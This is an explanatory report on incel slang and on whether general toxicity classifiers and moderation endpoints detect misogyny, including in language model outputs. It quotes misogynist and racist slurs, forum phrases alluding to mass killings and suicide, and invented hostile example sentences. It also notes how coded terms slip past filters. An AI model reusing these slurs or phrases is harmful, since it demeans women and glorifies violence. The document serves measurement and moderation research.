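# Incel Slang, Toxicity Classifiers and the Scoring of Misogyny in Language Model Outputs

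## Incel vocabulary and the classifiers that score harmful text

Incel slang is the vocabulary of a misogynist online subculture of men who call themselves "involuntary celibates". Toxicity classifiers are computer models that score text for how rude, hateful or abusive it is likely to be. Platforms use them to moderate comments, and AI researchers use them to grade what chatbots write. Most of these classifiers were trained on general web comments, where incel slang is rare. They may therefore miss misogyny expressed in coded words or flag harmless slang, and either error could distort a chatbot's misogyny score.

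### Who incels are

Prospect's *The secret language of incels* (2025) traces the word "incel" to a website that a woman named Alana started in Canada in 1997 as a supportive community for lonely virgins. She shortened "involuntary celibates" to "invcels". The term stayed in use after her involvement ended and became the name of a community of men who blame women for their own lack of sex.

*The incel lexicon* (Gothard, Dewhurst et al., 2021) places incels within the manosphere, a loose set of online communities joined by antifeminism. Its other members include men's rights activists, pick-up artists and Men Going Their Own Way, who renounce relationships with women. These groups share the idea of the "red pill", taken from the film *The Matrix*. A man who has swallowed it believes that women use feminism as a weapon against men. Many incels also accept the "black pill", which *Identity Construction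 in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (Yoder, Perry et al., 2023) describes as the belief that a man's genes determine his fate and no self-improvement will change it.

Most outsiders know of incels because of mass killings. Elliot Rodger murdered six people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. Alek Minassian killed ten people with a van in Toronto in 2018, an hour after praising Rodger on Facebook and announcing an "Incel Rebellion".

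### How the vocabulary grew

Linguists call a vocabulary like this a cryptolect: a system of words that members understand and outsiders mostly do not. Gothard and colleagues went looking for it by counting. They collected about 3.57 million comments from three incel forums on Reddit, plus a random sample of about 2.08 million comments from the whole site. Then they ranked every word by frequency in each collection and looked for the words whose ranks differed most. A word with ranks r₁ and r₂ contributes to the difference in proportion to

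|1/r₁^(1/3) − 1/r₂^(1/3)|^(3/4)

The cube roots keep the most common words from dominating the scores, though frequent words still count for a lot. "Foid", a slur for women, ranks around 48,000th in the random comments and 512th in the incel ones, which gives it a score of about 0.17. "Women" only moves from 516th to 27th, but it scores about 0.31 because it is so near the top of the incel list. The resulting lexicon of 22 terms therefore mixes coinages such as "foid", "roastie" and "blackpill" with ordinary words such as "ugly", "sex" and "personality". A text full of these words probably comes from an incel forum, but they are much weaker evidence that the text is misogynist.

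Incel slang stayed in use after Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and r/Braincels in September 2019. Users regrouped after each ban, and many of the terms returned to their earlier relative frequency. New terms also kept appearing. The share of comments with "foid" or "foids" began to rise in May 2018 and later levelled off.

After the first ban, some of the activity moved to a dedicated site, incels.is, and Yoder and colleagues analysed 6.2 million comments from it. They started from a general list of 19,050 English terms for groups of people. To find missing terms, they trained a word-embedding model on the forum (a model that places words near each other when they occur in similar contexts) and read through the neighbours of the terms they already had, which gave them 84 more. Adding these terms raised the count of mentions of identity groups from 6.46 million to 8.91 million, so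 the general list had missed more than a quarter of the mentions. Nearly a quarter of the mentions of women were derogatory coinages.

### How members build words

Much of this new vocabulary combines existing parts. *A Lexicon for Studying Radicalization in Incel Communities* (Klein and Golbeck, 2024) defines 64 words and affixes drawn from 9.2 million posts in five communities. The list includes affixes because members use them to form new words.

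The most productive suffix in incel slang is "-cel", which marks a kind of incel. The stem names either the supposed cause of his failure with women or something he does to cope with it, so a "wristcel" has thin wrists and a "gymcel" works out. The ending "-maxx" means pushing something to its maximum to attract women, as in "looksmaxxing" or "statusmaxxing". To "mog" a man is to dominate him, and to "heightmog" him is to do it by being taller. The ending "-pill" marks a belief that somebody has accepted, as in "redpilled" and "blackpilled". The ending "-oid", from "humanoid", gives "femoid" and its short form "foid", which class women as less than human.

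Yoder and colleagues found over 1,500 different words containing the string "cel" on incels.is. Some may be everyday words like "cancel", but many name varieties of incel. Members also coin new ones on the spot. In a thread that Klein and Golbeck reproduce, one user remarks that the forum has no proper epithet for Latino incels, and others reply with food names ending in "-cel". Klein and Golbeck therefore warn that their own list will become outdated.

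A post in their paper shows how dense the slang can be. It uses "JBW" for the idea that white men have an advantage in dating, "betabuxxing" for a man providing money to a woman, and "toilets" for women. It also contains a well-known racial slur. An outsider would spot the slur at once but could easily miss that "toilets" refers to women, so a classifier might correctly flag the post because of the slur and not the misogyny.

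Klein and Golbeck also coded each of their 64 entries, judging 46 dehumanizing, 17 racist and 17 misogynistic, with some overlap. Only about a quarter of the core vocabulary is misogynistic word by word, even though misogyny is the core of the ideology. Much of the hostility must lie in what members say with the other words.

### Four types of coded word

For the purpose of judging a classifier, it helps to sort the vocabulary by how far a word's appearance gives away its meaning.

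New slurs for women, such as "foid", have no innocent use. They are hard to recognize only because most people have rarely seen them and they seldom appear in collections of ordinary comments. Some are easier to recognize because they contain an older slur. *Race and the language of incels* (Bogetić, 2022) lists several insults for Asian women that combine "whore" with the name of a food.

Incels also give ordinary words hidden meanings, and "toilets" is about the harshest example. These words are dogwhistles, expressions that look unremarkable to the public but have a second, usually hostile, meaning for the in-group. Bogetić shows that they follow systematic patterns. Personal names stand for types of people: "Stacy" is a good-looking woman, "Becky" an average one, and "Tyrone" an attractive and supposedly aggressive Black man. Foods stand for ethnic groups, so "a curry" is an Indian man.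 In a small sample of 30 threads, Bogetić counted 56 different terms for race or ethnicity and classed 44 of them as incel innovations. Emoji can also be dogwhistles. Prospect mentions the kidney bean, which incels use to identify themselves, and the "100" sign, which alludes to the belief that 80 per cent of women pursue the top 20 per cent of men.

A third type of term refers to attackers or suicide. The word "hERo" capitalizes Rodger's initials, "go ER" means to commit a mass killing, and "rope" means suicide. The forum's stock phrase "cope, rope or go ER" lists the options a black-pilled incel supposedly has. The phrase invites violence, although it contains no swearwords and doesn't mention women. Rodger's own violence came with a 137-page manifesto blaming women.

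The rest is in-group talk that does no obvious harm, such as "gymcel", "heightmog", or "dotacel" for an incel who presumably plays the video game Dota. The sorting has to apply to each use of a word, because the same word can be harmful in one sentence and harmless in another. Yoder and colleagues paraphrase a post claiming that men "mog femoids across the board", but a teenager might use the same verb about a friend's haircut.

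Teenagers use incel slang. AP's *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026) reports that usage of "mogging" rose by 210% in 2026, and that Collins describes it as a mostly playful and ironic word for upstaging somebody. Dictionary.com picked "maxxing" within about a week of Collins's choice, according to Képernyőidő's *Mit jelent a mogging és a maxxing?* (2026). Time magazine listed both "looksmaxxing" and "mogging" among its words of the year, according to Jacobo's *Why 'maxxing' and 'rizz' really aren't ruining the language* (2026). Less than three years earlier, Klein and Golbeck had written that the terms in their lexicon were used almost exclusively by incels, though they allowed that some might spread.

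The writer John Ganz traces "mogging" to the manosphere abbreviation AMOG, "alpha of the group". In *The Incelization of the Lifeworld*, Ganz (2026) argues that people who use the slang jokingly, even with heavy irony, still end up ranking one another as incels do. He may well be right about the culture, but a classifier has to score the individual joke, and it would be odd to score a joke about a haircut as misogyny.

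### What the instruments measure

A general classifier is a model trained on broad online text to score toxicity or hate, without specialising in misogyny or in one community. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Google's *Get started with Perspective API* shows how a user sends the text of a comment and the names of the attributes to score, and gets back a score for each.

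The main attribute is toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Other attributes include insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, but there is none for misogyny or sexism. The model learned from comments labelled by human raters. If six of ten raters tagged a comment as toxic, its label was 0.6. According to Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the model, the model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic.

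Perspective's score predicts what share of readers would find a comment toxic. A question on GitHub, the code-sharing site, reproduces Perspective's own explanation that if "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, about eight in ten people would perceive it as toxic. People often mistake a higher score for a sign that the comment is more vicious.

Misogyny is a different concept to measure. In *Down Girl* (2017), the philosopher Kate Manne treats it as the hostility that enforces a patriarchal order, which women meet when they break, or seem to break, norms that expect them to serve men. Adapted to single texts, her account gives a working definition. A text is misogynist if it expresses or encourages hostility or contempt towards women as women, or presents them as deserving control or punishment for withholding what men are supposedly owed. Because Manne's account concerns what women face rather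 than what any particular man feels, it can be applied to a language model's output without settling whether the model hates anyone.

Toxicity and misogyny overlap, but a text can have one without the other. "You are an idiot" is toxic and has nothing to do with women. A courteous paragraph arguing that women choose partners badly, and that the state should choose for them, is misogynist but might drive few readers away. So even a classifier that measured toxicity perfectly would make mistakes as a measure of misogyny. Any errors caused by coded words would add to these mistakes.

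### Other instruments in use

Detoxify is the usual open alternative to Perspective. Hanu's *unbiased toxic roberta* describes three models: one trained on Wikipedia comments, one on Civil Comments (comments labelled for the identities they mention) and a multilingual one trained on both. Up to ten annotators rated each comment on a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", using definitions that closely follow Perspective's. The Wikipedia model's average AUC on Wikipedia comments is 0.986, close to the maximum of 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Hanu cautions that a comment containing swearwords is likely to score as toxic whatever its tone or intent.

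AI companies also offer moderation endpoints, services that check text against the company's own categories of harm. OpenAI's endpoint returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The closest to misogyny is "hate", which covers hatred based on gender along with race, religion, disability and several other grounds, so a high score does not show which group the text attacks. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy by category, using a measure that summarises performance over all possible thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. "Hate" gets 0.790 and "harassment" 0.832, against 0.950 for "sexual". OpenAI also warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing to produce, so anyone using the endpoint to grade chatbots could mistake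 a refusal for harmful output.

Two newer kinds of instrument are themselves language models. A guard model is trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. An LLM judge is a general language model, like those behind ordinary chatbots, that a researcher prompts to score another model's output. With these instruments, unlike Perspective, the researcher can describe in words what to measure. A judge's instructions can include the working definition of misogyny above and even a glossary of incel terms, but how well the judge applies them has to be tested.

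### From a score to a label

Counting misogynist texts from classifier scores requires a threshold above which a text is flagged. A post that scores 0.6 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The choice of threshold is partly a convention. A commenter in the GitHub discussion suggests 0.7 as a starting point for Detoxify and adds that the right value depends on which kind of mistake the user can better tolerate.

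There are two kinds of mistake. The table shows them for a classifier that stands in as a detector of misogyny, with invented examples.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Misogynist text** | True positive: a post saying "I hate all women" | False negative: a post that calls women "toilets" |
| **Text that is not misogynist** | False positive: a joke about getting mogged by a friend's haircut | True negative: a question about train times |

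Lowering the threshold removes some false negatives but usually adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. If the "toilets" post and the question about train times both score 0.1, no threshold separates them. Thresholds can also become outdated, because the underlying model may change. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading its endpoint and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

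### How classifiers came to grade language models

Perspective was built for comment sections. Its best-known use in AI evaluation is in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which tested how readily language models produce toxic text. The researchers took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and picked 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity. They split each sentence in two and gave the first half to five models as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and the researchers scored them all with Perspective.

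At a toxicity threshold of 0.5, GPT-3, the largest of the five models, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts. It also did so for 50% of the non-toxic prompts, which was more worrying.

Gehman and colleagues say they relied on Perspective because human raters could not have read that much text. Three of them checked two small samples by hand, neither of which targeted incel slang. Their judgments agreed with Perspective's 88% of the time on 100 web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% of the time on 100 texts written by GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.65. The gap in agreement could be chance with samples this small, but the drop in correlation is harder to attribute to chance. It is an early sign that a classifier's accuracy on human writing may not carry over to machine writing.

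The design also uses Perspective twice, once to sort the prompts and once to grade the results. If Perspective gives low scores to some kind of hostility, such a study would count it as harmless at both stages, and the error would not be visible in the final numbers.

Other researchers soon adopted the method. *GLaM* (2021), the paper on a large Google language model, used the same prompts and classifier, following two earlier studies that it cited. Perspective became a common measure of model toxicity.

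According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Researchers will not be able to score new slang with Perspective after it closes, but they can still test Detoxify's models on it if they download and keep them.

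## Why a general classifier might misread coded words

There are at least six reasons to expect a general classifier to misread incel posts. Some concern the words themselves, others how developers collected their labels, and one the choice to measure toxicity at all. Depending on the reason, the classifier would either miss misogyny or detect it in harmless posts.

Five short sentences illustrate the predictions. The self-improvement advice is a real forum post taken from *IYKYK* (short for "if you know, you know"), a study of extremist slang by de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025). The others are made up.

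| | Sentence | Misogynist? |
|---|---|---|
| **Coded slur** | "A foid will always lie to you." | Yes |
| **Civil doctrine** | "Society would be calmer if the state chose husbands for women." | Yes |
| **Advice** | "You should gymcel to looksmaxx and healthmaxx primarily." | No |
| **Despair** | "I am a disgusting, worthless freak and I will die alone." | No |
| **Critic** | "Calling women 'foids' is disgusting, and he should be ashamed." | No |

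The advice means roughly "work out, mainly for your looks and your health". The civil doctrine counts as misogynist under the working definition because it presents women as needing others to control whom they marry.

### Rare words in pieces

Many text classifiers have a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments, and they split rarer words into fragments. *Superbizarre Is Not Superb* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2021) examines how this affects BERT, a Google language model that many toxicity classifiers build on.

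They argue that BERT gets a word's meaning in one of two ways. If the word was common in the training text, the model has stored its meaning, so an odd split does little harm. BERT splits "mobilize" into "mob", "ili" and "ze", but it can still learn the word because it occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia. If the word is rare, the model has to compute a meaning from the fragments, and a bad split can lead to the wrong one. "Superbizarre" is a negative word, but BERT's split attaches the "b" of "bizarre" to the prefix, which produces an association with "superb".

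If a classifier splits "foid" into "fo" and "id", neither fragment has any connection with contempt for women. A sentence containing "foid" should therefore score lower than the same sentence with a familiar slur, so the predicted error is a false negative. The classifier has the whole word "toilets" in its vocabulary, but only as the bathroom fixture, so it misses the hostile meaning there too.

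Bad splits have a real but modest effect on a classifier's performance. Hofmann and colleagues trained a second version of BERT that split words at meaningful boundaries, such as the one between "super" and "bizarre". Both versions had to guess from a single word whether it came from favourable or unfavourable Amazon reviews. The better splits raised the F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, from 0.624 to 0.639. On a task of sorting Reddit words by topic, the score rose from 0.664 to 0.701. For words that occurred more than 500 times, the ordinary splits did about as well or better. These tests used single words, and a whole sentence usually gives a classifier more information.

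Newer classifiers may avoid this form of the problem. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Jigsaw and Google that reads raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns its own way of grouping them. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages. English was still on the older system then, but Jigsaw planned to move it. A byte-level model doesn't split words into fixed fragments, but it still needs examples of "foid" in hostile sentences to learn that the word is hostile.

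### Raters who did not know the words

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw obtained its toxicity labels. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Their instructions included eight examples, but they did not see the conversation the comment came from. Jigsaw then combined their ratings into a single label.

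A crowd worker who has never seen "foid" may well take it for a typing error. If most of the ten do so, the comment is labelled harmless and the model learns from that label. More training text can fix a bad split, but it would reinforce this mistake if the new comments had the same wrong labels. The developer's accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the mistake either if similar raters labelled the test data. The predicted error is again a false negative on the coded slur. Ignorance of slang can't explain a low score on the civil doctrine, which contains no slang.

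De Kock and colleagues instead hired doctoral researchers who specialise in the online rhetoric of such groups to judge which words were incel slang, and gave them ten example posts for each word. It is hard to say how often Jigsaw's raters saw incel slang, if at all. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a critical review based on 241 papers that use or study the service, faults Jigsaw for not documenting who its raters were, even though raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they label as toxic in contested cases.

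### Swearwords and names of groups

Hanu warns that Detoxify tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the intent. The names of groups can cause a similar problem. Hartmann and colleagues recall that an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The word "gay" had appeared too often in abusive training comments. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw responded by listing 51 common identity terms and adding Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as non-toxic examples. This worked well for the terms on the list.

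A classifier that relies on such cues is likely to make errors in both directions. It is likely to score the civil doctrine too low, because the doctrine contains no swearwords or insults. It is also likely to score the despairing post and the critic's complaint too high, because both contain "disgusting" and the post also contains "worthless" and "freak".

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) tested how Perspective scores coded words. They took 237 hateful sentence templates with a gap for the name of a group, and filled the gap with a plain name, a slur or a dogwhistle, producing 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective gave lower toxicity scores to the sentences with dogwhistles. More surprisingly, sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than those with plain names. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not recognise some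 slurs as referring to groups of people. Their terms were racist, antisemitic and transphobic, so applying the result to incel words for women is an inference. But it suggests that replacing "women" with "foid" could lower a sentence's score, because the sentence would lose the word "women" without gaining anything that the classifier associates with hostility.

Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, replaced direct mentions of Jews in German posts with coded terms. Perspective's scores fell in most cases but rose in some.

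### Text without its conversation

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text and gets no information about the sender, the target or the conversation. The same text therefore gets the same score in every context.

The despairing post attacks its own writer, and the critic's complaint repeats somebody else's slur. A classifier without this information should produce false positives on both. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of misogyny detection in synthetic posts that mix Hindi and English, found that systems that rely on lists of slurs wrongly flag people who condemn abuse. Mihaljević and Steffen likewise found that Perspective could not distinguish a text's stance even at a basic level. Missing context can also cause false negatives, since a reader has to know which forum a post came from to understand what "toilets"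 means.

Context may matter less than this suggests. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had people rate comments with and without the previous comment and the discussion title. Context affected the toxicity labels of only 5.2% of comments in their first dataset, and it did not make classifiers more accurate.

Those comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, though, where hostility is probably less coded. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to incel slang, using 1,120 Italian Facebook comments that were all implicitly misogynist. With instructions in English, a language model recognised 77% of them from the comment alone and 89% when it was also given the headline of the news article. With instructions in Italian, the improvement was smaller, from 84% to 87%. Because every comment was misogynist, the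 experiment can't show whether headlines also cause false alarms.

### Rudeness and misogyny

Even with informed raters, up-to-date training data and access to the full conversation, a classifier would still measure toxicity, and a polite sentence like the civil doctrine is not necessarily toxic.

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away. Under the instructions to raters, which Rieder and Skop quote, either condition is enough, so a comment also qualifies if it is "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Hartmann and colleagues criticise this as a gap between the concept Jigsaw advertised and the one its raters applied.

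The gap might help with the civil doctrine, because a rater who finds it perfectly polite could still judge that many women would leave a discussion where people talk like this. A middling score is therefore a better guess than a score near zero, but it would still be a false negative at a typical threshold.

Whether a comment drives people away also depends on who is reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, which suggests that some toxic content holds readers' attention. Members of an incel forum presumably come for the doctrine, so it would not drive them away.

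The mismatch also produces false positives. The despairing post is rude by most standards, so a toxicity classifier might be right to give it a high score, but a researcher would be wrong to count that score as misogyny.

### Vocabulary that outruns the model

When Rieder and Skop wrote in 2021, the latest numbered release of Perspective's toxicity model dated from August 2018. Gothard and colleagues found that "foid" began to spread only in May 2018, so Jigsaw had probably collected and labelled most of that model's training comments before the word became common. Jigsaw later retrained the model, but Hartmann and colleagues note that it published no log of changes, so outsiders can't tell when a given word entered the training data.

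*HALTT* (2026), a project to build a historical lexicon of hate, cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on text from long before or after their training period. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Over that period, most became worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones, as one would expect if they misclassify newer forms of hostility as harmless. Perspective was an exception, as its F1 score for hateful posts moved between 0.35 and 0.51 with no steady decline.

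*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes users adopting new or coded terms, such as "salads", to get hateful posts past filters. De Kock and colleagues think incel slang serves more to signal membership than to conceal meaning. In either case, an older classifier might misread the terms.

An ageing classifier can produce false positives too. One trained when "mogging" was mainly an incel word could have learned to treat it as a sign of hostility, and would then wrongly flag a teenager's joke. It might flag "looksmaxx" in the gym advice for the same reason.

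### The predictions side by side

The next table gives the errors that these explanations predict. None of them is a measured score.

| Sentence | Predicted error | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Coded slur** | False negative | Rare word split into neutral pieces; raters who didn't know it; no familiar name for women; word newer than the training data |
| **Civil doctrine** | False negative | No swearwords or insults; polite misogyny need not be toxic |
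| **Advice** | Usually none, but possibly a false positive | Slang that the classifier associates with hostile forums |
| **Despair** | False positive | Insulting words; no information that the writer is the target; toxicity mistaken for misogyny |
| **Critic** | False positive | Insulting words; no recognition that the writer is quoting |

We couldn't determine from a low score alone which of the four causes led the classifier to misread the coded slur, and the causes need different fixes. Retraining on newer comments might help with a new word, but it would help little if the new raters didn't understand the word either.

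A classifier that has never learned "foid" can't rate the critic's complaint as more toxic because it contains that word. Once the classifier has learned that "foid" is a slur, it should score coded abuse more accurately, but it may also mistake the critic's complaint for abuse.

It's also unclear what counts as a high score. Jigsaw interprets a score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, which is too simple because Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. In such a dataset, a score of 0.8 would correspond to odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only one comment in 20 on a real website is toxic, those odds fall to 4 to 19 by Bayes' rule, a probability of about 17%. This calculation assumes that the score is a calibrated probability on the balanced data, which it may not be. Comparing the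 scores of two nearly identical sentences is safer than interpreting either score alone.

### Reasons to expect fewer errors

Coded words often appear beside ordinary insults that a classifier could easily catch, like the racial slur in the post with "toilets". *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) found that incel communities score higher on Perspective's toxicity measure than most other parts of the manosphere, so the classifier clearly detects some of the toxicity there. But a community's average score is weak evidence of how the classifier handles single posts. The typical post in the incel forum data that de Kock and colleagues collected has only 44 characters, or about eight words, which leaves little room for an ordinary insult beside a coded word.

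A classifier might also recognize new slang by its reused word parts. Of the 1,401 incel terms that de Kock and colleagues confirmed, 570 contain "pill", "mog", "maxx", "cel", "chad", "cuck" or "oid". A classifier that has learned what "femoid" means could plausibly infer something about a new word ending in "-oid". *HABERTOR* (2020), a paper on a hate speech detector, argues more generally that splitting words into pieces helps with rare words, including deliberately misspelled insults.

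Di Bonaventura and colleagues provide mixed evidence on this. They replaced ordinary words in 341 sentences with new words of the same meaning and counted how often each model's classification changed. On average, words built from existing parts caused the most changes, which counts against the idea that familiar parts help. Yet Perspective's classification changed for only 2.94% of the sentences, or about ten. This is weak evidence against the prediction about rare words, because the new words were terms like "doomscrolling", which would seldom determine whether a sentence is hostile.

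Recognising the parts of a coded word may not be enough to classify it correctly. "Gymcel" is harmless despite its ending, so a classifier that treated "-cel" as a warning sign might miss fewer misogynistic terms but would wrongly flag harmless ones.

The strongest objection is that later training data contain the slang. Lees and colleagues pretrained Jigsaw's newer model partly on about 4.6 billion comments and messages, mostly from online forums. (In pretraining, a model learns general patterns of language before it sees any toxicity labels.) De Kock and colleagues found that further training on incel posts made a classifier better at detecting misogynist hate speech. Perspective also seems to have learned more slurs over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*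 with a later version. Among the prompts that had changed from non-toxic to toxic, the largest rises seemed to be for text containing slurs.

This objection considerably weakens the argument about rare words, at least for well-established ones like "foid". It weakens the argument about uninformed raters less, because a model learns from pretraining how people use a word, but pretraining does not correct a wrong label. Developers also commonly remove toxic text from pretraining data, as de Kock and colleagues point out, and incel posts would be obvious candidates.

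None of these objections applies to incel doctrine stated in civil language, because it contains no slang for a classifier to learn and no insults for it to detect. The prediction that a classifier will miss such text therefore seems the safest of the five.

### What would refute the predictions

The sentence templates of Mendelsohn and colleagues are a good model for a test, with one addition. Changing "A woman will always lie to you" to "A foid will always lie to you" both removes a familiar group name and adds an unfamiliar word. A third version with a meaningless word, such as "A blick will always lie to you", would help separate the two effects. If the "foid" sentence scores well above the "blick" sentence, the classifier has learned something about the slur, but if they score the same, it probably hasn't.

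Each of the six explanations needs its own test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare words in pieces** | Compare equally rare slurs that the classifier splits at sensible and at misleading points | The scores are the same |
| **Uninformed raters** | Ask ordinary raters and specialists to label the same coded posts | Ordinary raters find as much hostility as specialists do |
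| **Swearwords and group names** | Add them to harmless posts and remove them from hostile ones | The scores barely move |
| **Missing context** | Show raters incel posts with and without the thread | Their labels stay the same |
| **Toxicity is not misogyny** | Score polite and rude versions of the same misogynist claim | The polite versions score as high as the rude ones |
| **Ageing vocabulary** | Score posts from successive years with one unchanged model | Errors are no more common in later years |

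The test for context has to use human labels because Perspective would return the same score with or without the thread. The test for ageing needs a model that stays fixed, so it can't use Perspective live, and a saved copy of Detoxify is the better choice.

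## Tests of general classifiers on labelled examples

To measure how often a classifier is wrong, researchers run it on texts that people have already labelled and count the disagreements. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, did this on a large scale. Between March and August 2024 they sent over five million queries to five commercial services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and similar tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. (Their audit is a different paper from the 2026 review of Perspective cited earlier, whose first author is also called Hartmann.)

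### Implicit and explicit hate

The audit used four datasets. Roughly half the texts in each are harmless. The hateful texts in Civil Comments and HateXplain are mostly explicit, while those in ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) are mostly implicit, meaning they express contempt for a group without slurs, swearwords or threats. The table shows Perspective's results.

| Dataset | Hateful texts | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | AUC |
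|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Implicit, partly machine-written | 75.4% | 1.2% | 82.9% |
| SBIC | Implicit, written by people | 55% | 21.8% | 73.9% |
| Civil Comments | Explicit, long | 20.9% | 3.3% | 97.2% |
| HateXplain | Explicit, short | 20.6% | 42.3% | 70.2% |

Perspective missed about three in four hateful texts in ToxiGen but only one in five in Civil Comments. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have had an advantage there. But it missed almost the same share in HateXplain, which comes from other researchers.

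Other services had trouble with ToxiGen too. Amazon's tool missed 51.9% of the hateful texts and Microsoft's missed 63.9%. Google's missed 35.5% but also flagged 39.1% of the harmless ones.

ToxiGen includes the claim that the amount of melanin in a person's skin correlates with their worth as a person. Like the invented sentence about the state choosing husbands for women, it puts a contemptuous doctrine in calm, almost bureaucratic language. The ToxiGen result therefore supports the prediction that a general classifier will miss politely worded incel doctrine.

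The true miss rate on ToxiGen is probably somewhat below 75%, because some of the labels are doubtful. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the errors from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged about 11% of the texts Perspective had supposedly missed to be harmless and were unsure about another 12%, which leaves a large majority as real misses.

### Why a high AUC can go with many misses

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen despite an AUC of 82.9%. This is possible because AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks texts.

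AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of hateful texts that a classifier catches against the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random hateful text outscores a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

Suppose three hateful sentences score 0.60, 0.35 and 0.30, and three harmless ones score 0.32, 0.20 and 0.10. There are nine ways to pair a hateful sentence with a harmless one. The hateful sentence scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 89%. But a threshold of 0.5 catches only one of the three hateful sentences, while lowering it to 0.25 catches all three and also flags one harmless sentence.

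Something similar probably happened on ToxiGen, where most of the hateful texts scored below the threshold but still tended to score above the harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect that the thresholds contributed to the errors.

By a rough calculation, a better threshold might make Perspective miss about 25% of the hateful texts instead of 75%, but it would wrongly flag about 25% of the harmless ones, which is a lot of false alarms. The calculation uses the AUC of 82.9% and assumes that the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width. A researcher would need labelled examples of the kind of text being scored to find the threshold, because the best one for ToxiGen may be a poor one for incel posts.

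### Hate against women

Hartmann and colleagues conclude from their audit that the services were consistently most accurate on texts about women, which is evidence against the worry that general classifiers are bad at detecting misogyny. They calculated a separate AUC for each of eight groups by mixing texts about that group half and half with texts from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 90% for women, compared with 73% for LGBTQIA+ people and 72% for Latin Americans.

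The audit's detailed figures support a weaker conclusion. On ToxiGen, four of the five services did best on women. In the ten equivalent results for Civil Comments and HateXplain, women came first only once, though Perspective still did well on them, with AUCs of 94% and 89%. The audit therefore gives no sign that general classifiers are unusually bad at detecting hostility to women, and offers some evidence that they detect it better than hostility to other groups.

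A good AUC on ordinary sentences about women doesn't show how a classifier scores coded words such as "foid" or "toilets". None of the four datasets was designed to cover incel slang, so they probably contain very little of it. Only 202 of the ToxiGen texts concern women, and half of those are harmless. A classifier with an AUC of 90% can also miss many harmful texts if its threshold is badly chosen.

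The audit's closest category to coded vocabulary is hate that refers to its target by an unfamiliar name. The researchers found this in about 15% of the misses they examined for Amazon's tool and 8% of those for Perspective. Their examples include slurs for Jews and Muslims that the services apparently didn't recognise. "Foid" could be missed for the same reason, but these figures are shares of the misses, so they don't show how often the services miss hate that uses an unfamiliar name.

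The audit also tested how much the group named in a sentence affects its score, by swapping, for instance, "women" for "men" or "Jewish" for "Christian" in otherwise identical sentences. Across the five services, "Being female is fun" received an average toxicity score of 0.16 and "Being male is fun" 0.18. "Being Jewish is fun" received 0.40 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. Over the full set of sentences, however, the services tended to score sentences about women slightly higher than those about men.

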